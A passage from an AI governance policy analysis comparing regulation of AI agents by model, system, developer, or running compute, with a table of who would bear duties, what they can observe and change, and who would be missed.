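Rules on running compute might put duties on only a few companies, since Ansari's survey of available measures relied mainly on four providers, but each would have to watch a very large number of customers. Rules on traffic between agents would cover far more parties, because any website or bank that deals with an agent might have to check its identity.

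| Approach | Who would have duties | Roughly how many | What they can observe | What they can change | Who is missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Developers of models above a compute threshold | About 165 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, from far fewer firms | Training, weights and their own test results | Training, safeguards and release | Capable models below the threshold, and builders who only add software |
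| System | Builders whose systems far exceed their models | Perhaps hundreds, among thousands of ordinary builders | The tools, instructions and other parts they combined | The system's design and permissions | Criminals, and firms that don't report themselves |
| Developer | Firms above a spending or revenue line | Perhaps two to twenty | All their own models, internal agents and research, and customers' requests | Research, security, release and customers' access | Builders who train nothing, and smaller firms with strong models |
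| Running compute | Model hosts and cloud companies | A few large ones, and an uncertain number of small ones | Accounts, amounts of use and sometimes content | Answers, access and rentals | Anyone running a downloaded model on private machines |

The rows overlap. Google trains models, builds agents and rents out machines, so it appears in all four, and OpenAI and Anthropic appear in at least three. A regulator that already supervises the largest developers could therefore add duties on running compute without finding many more companies, and it could begin regulating systems with the ones those companies build. If it extended the rules to independent builders, though, nearly every firm it added would be new to it.
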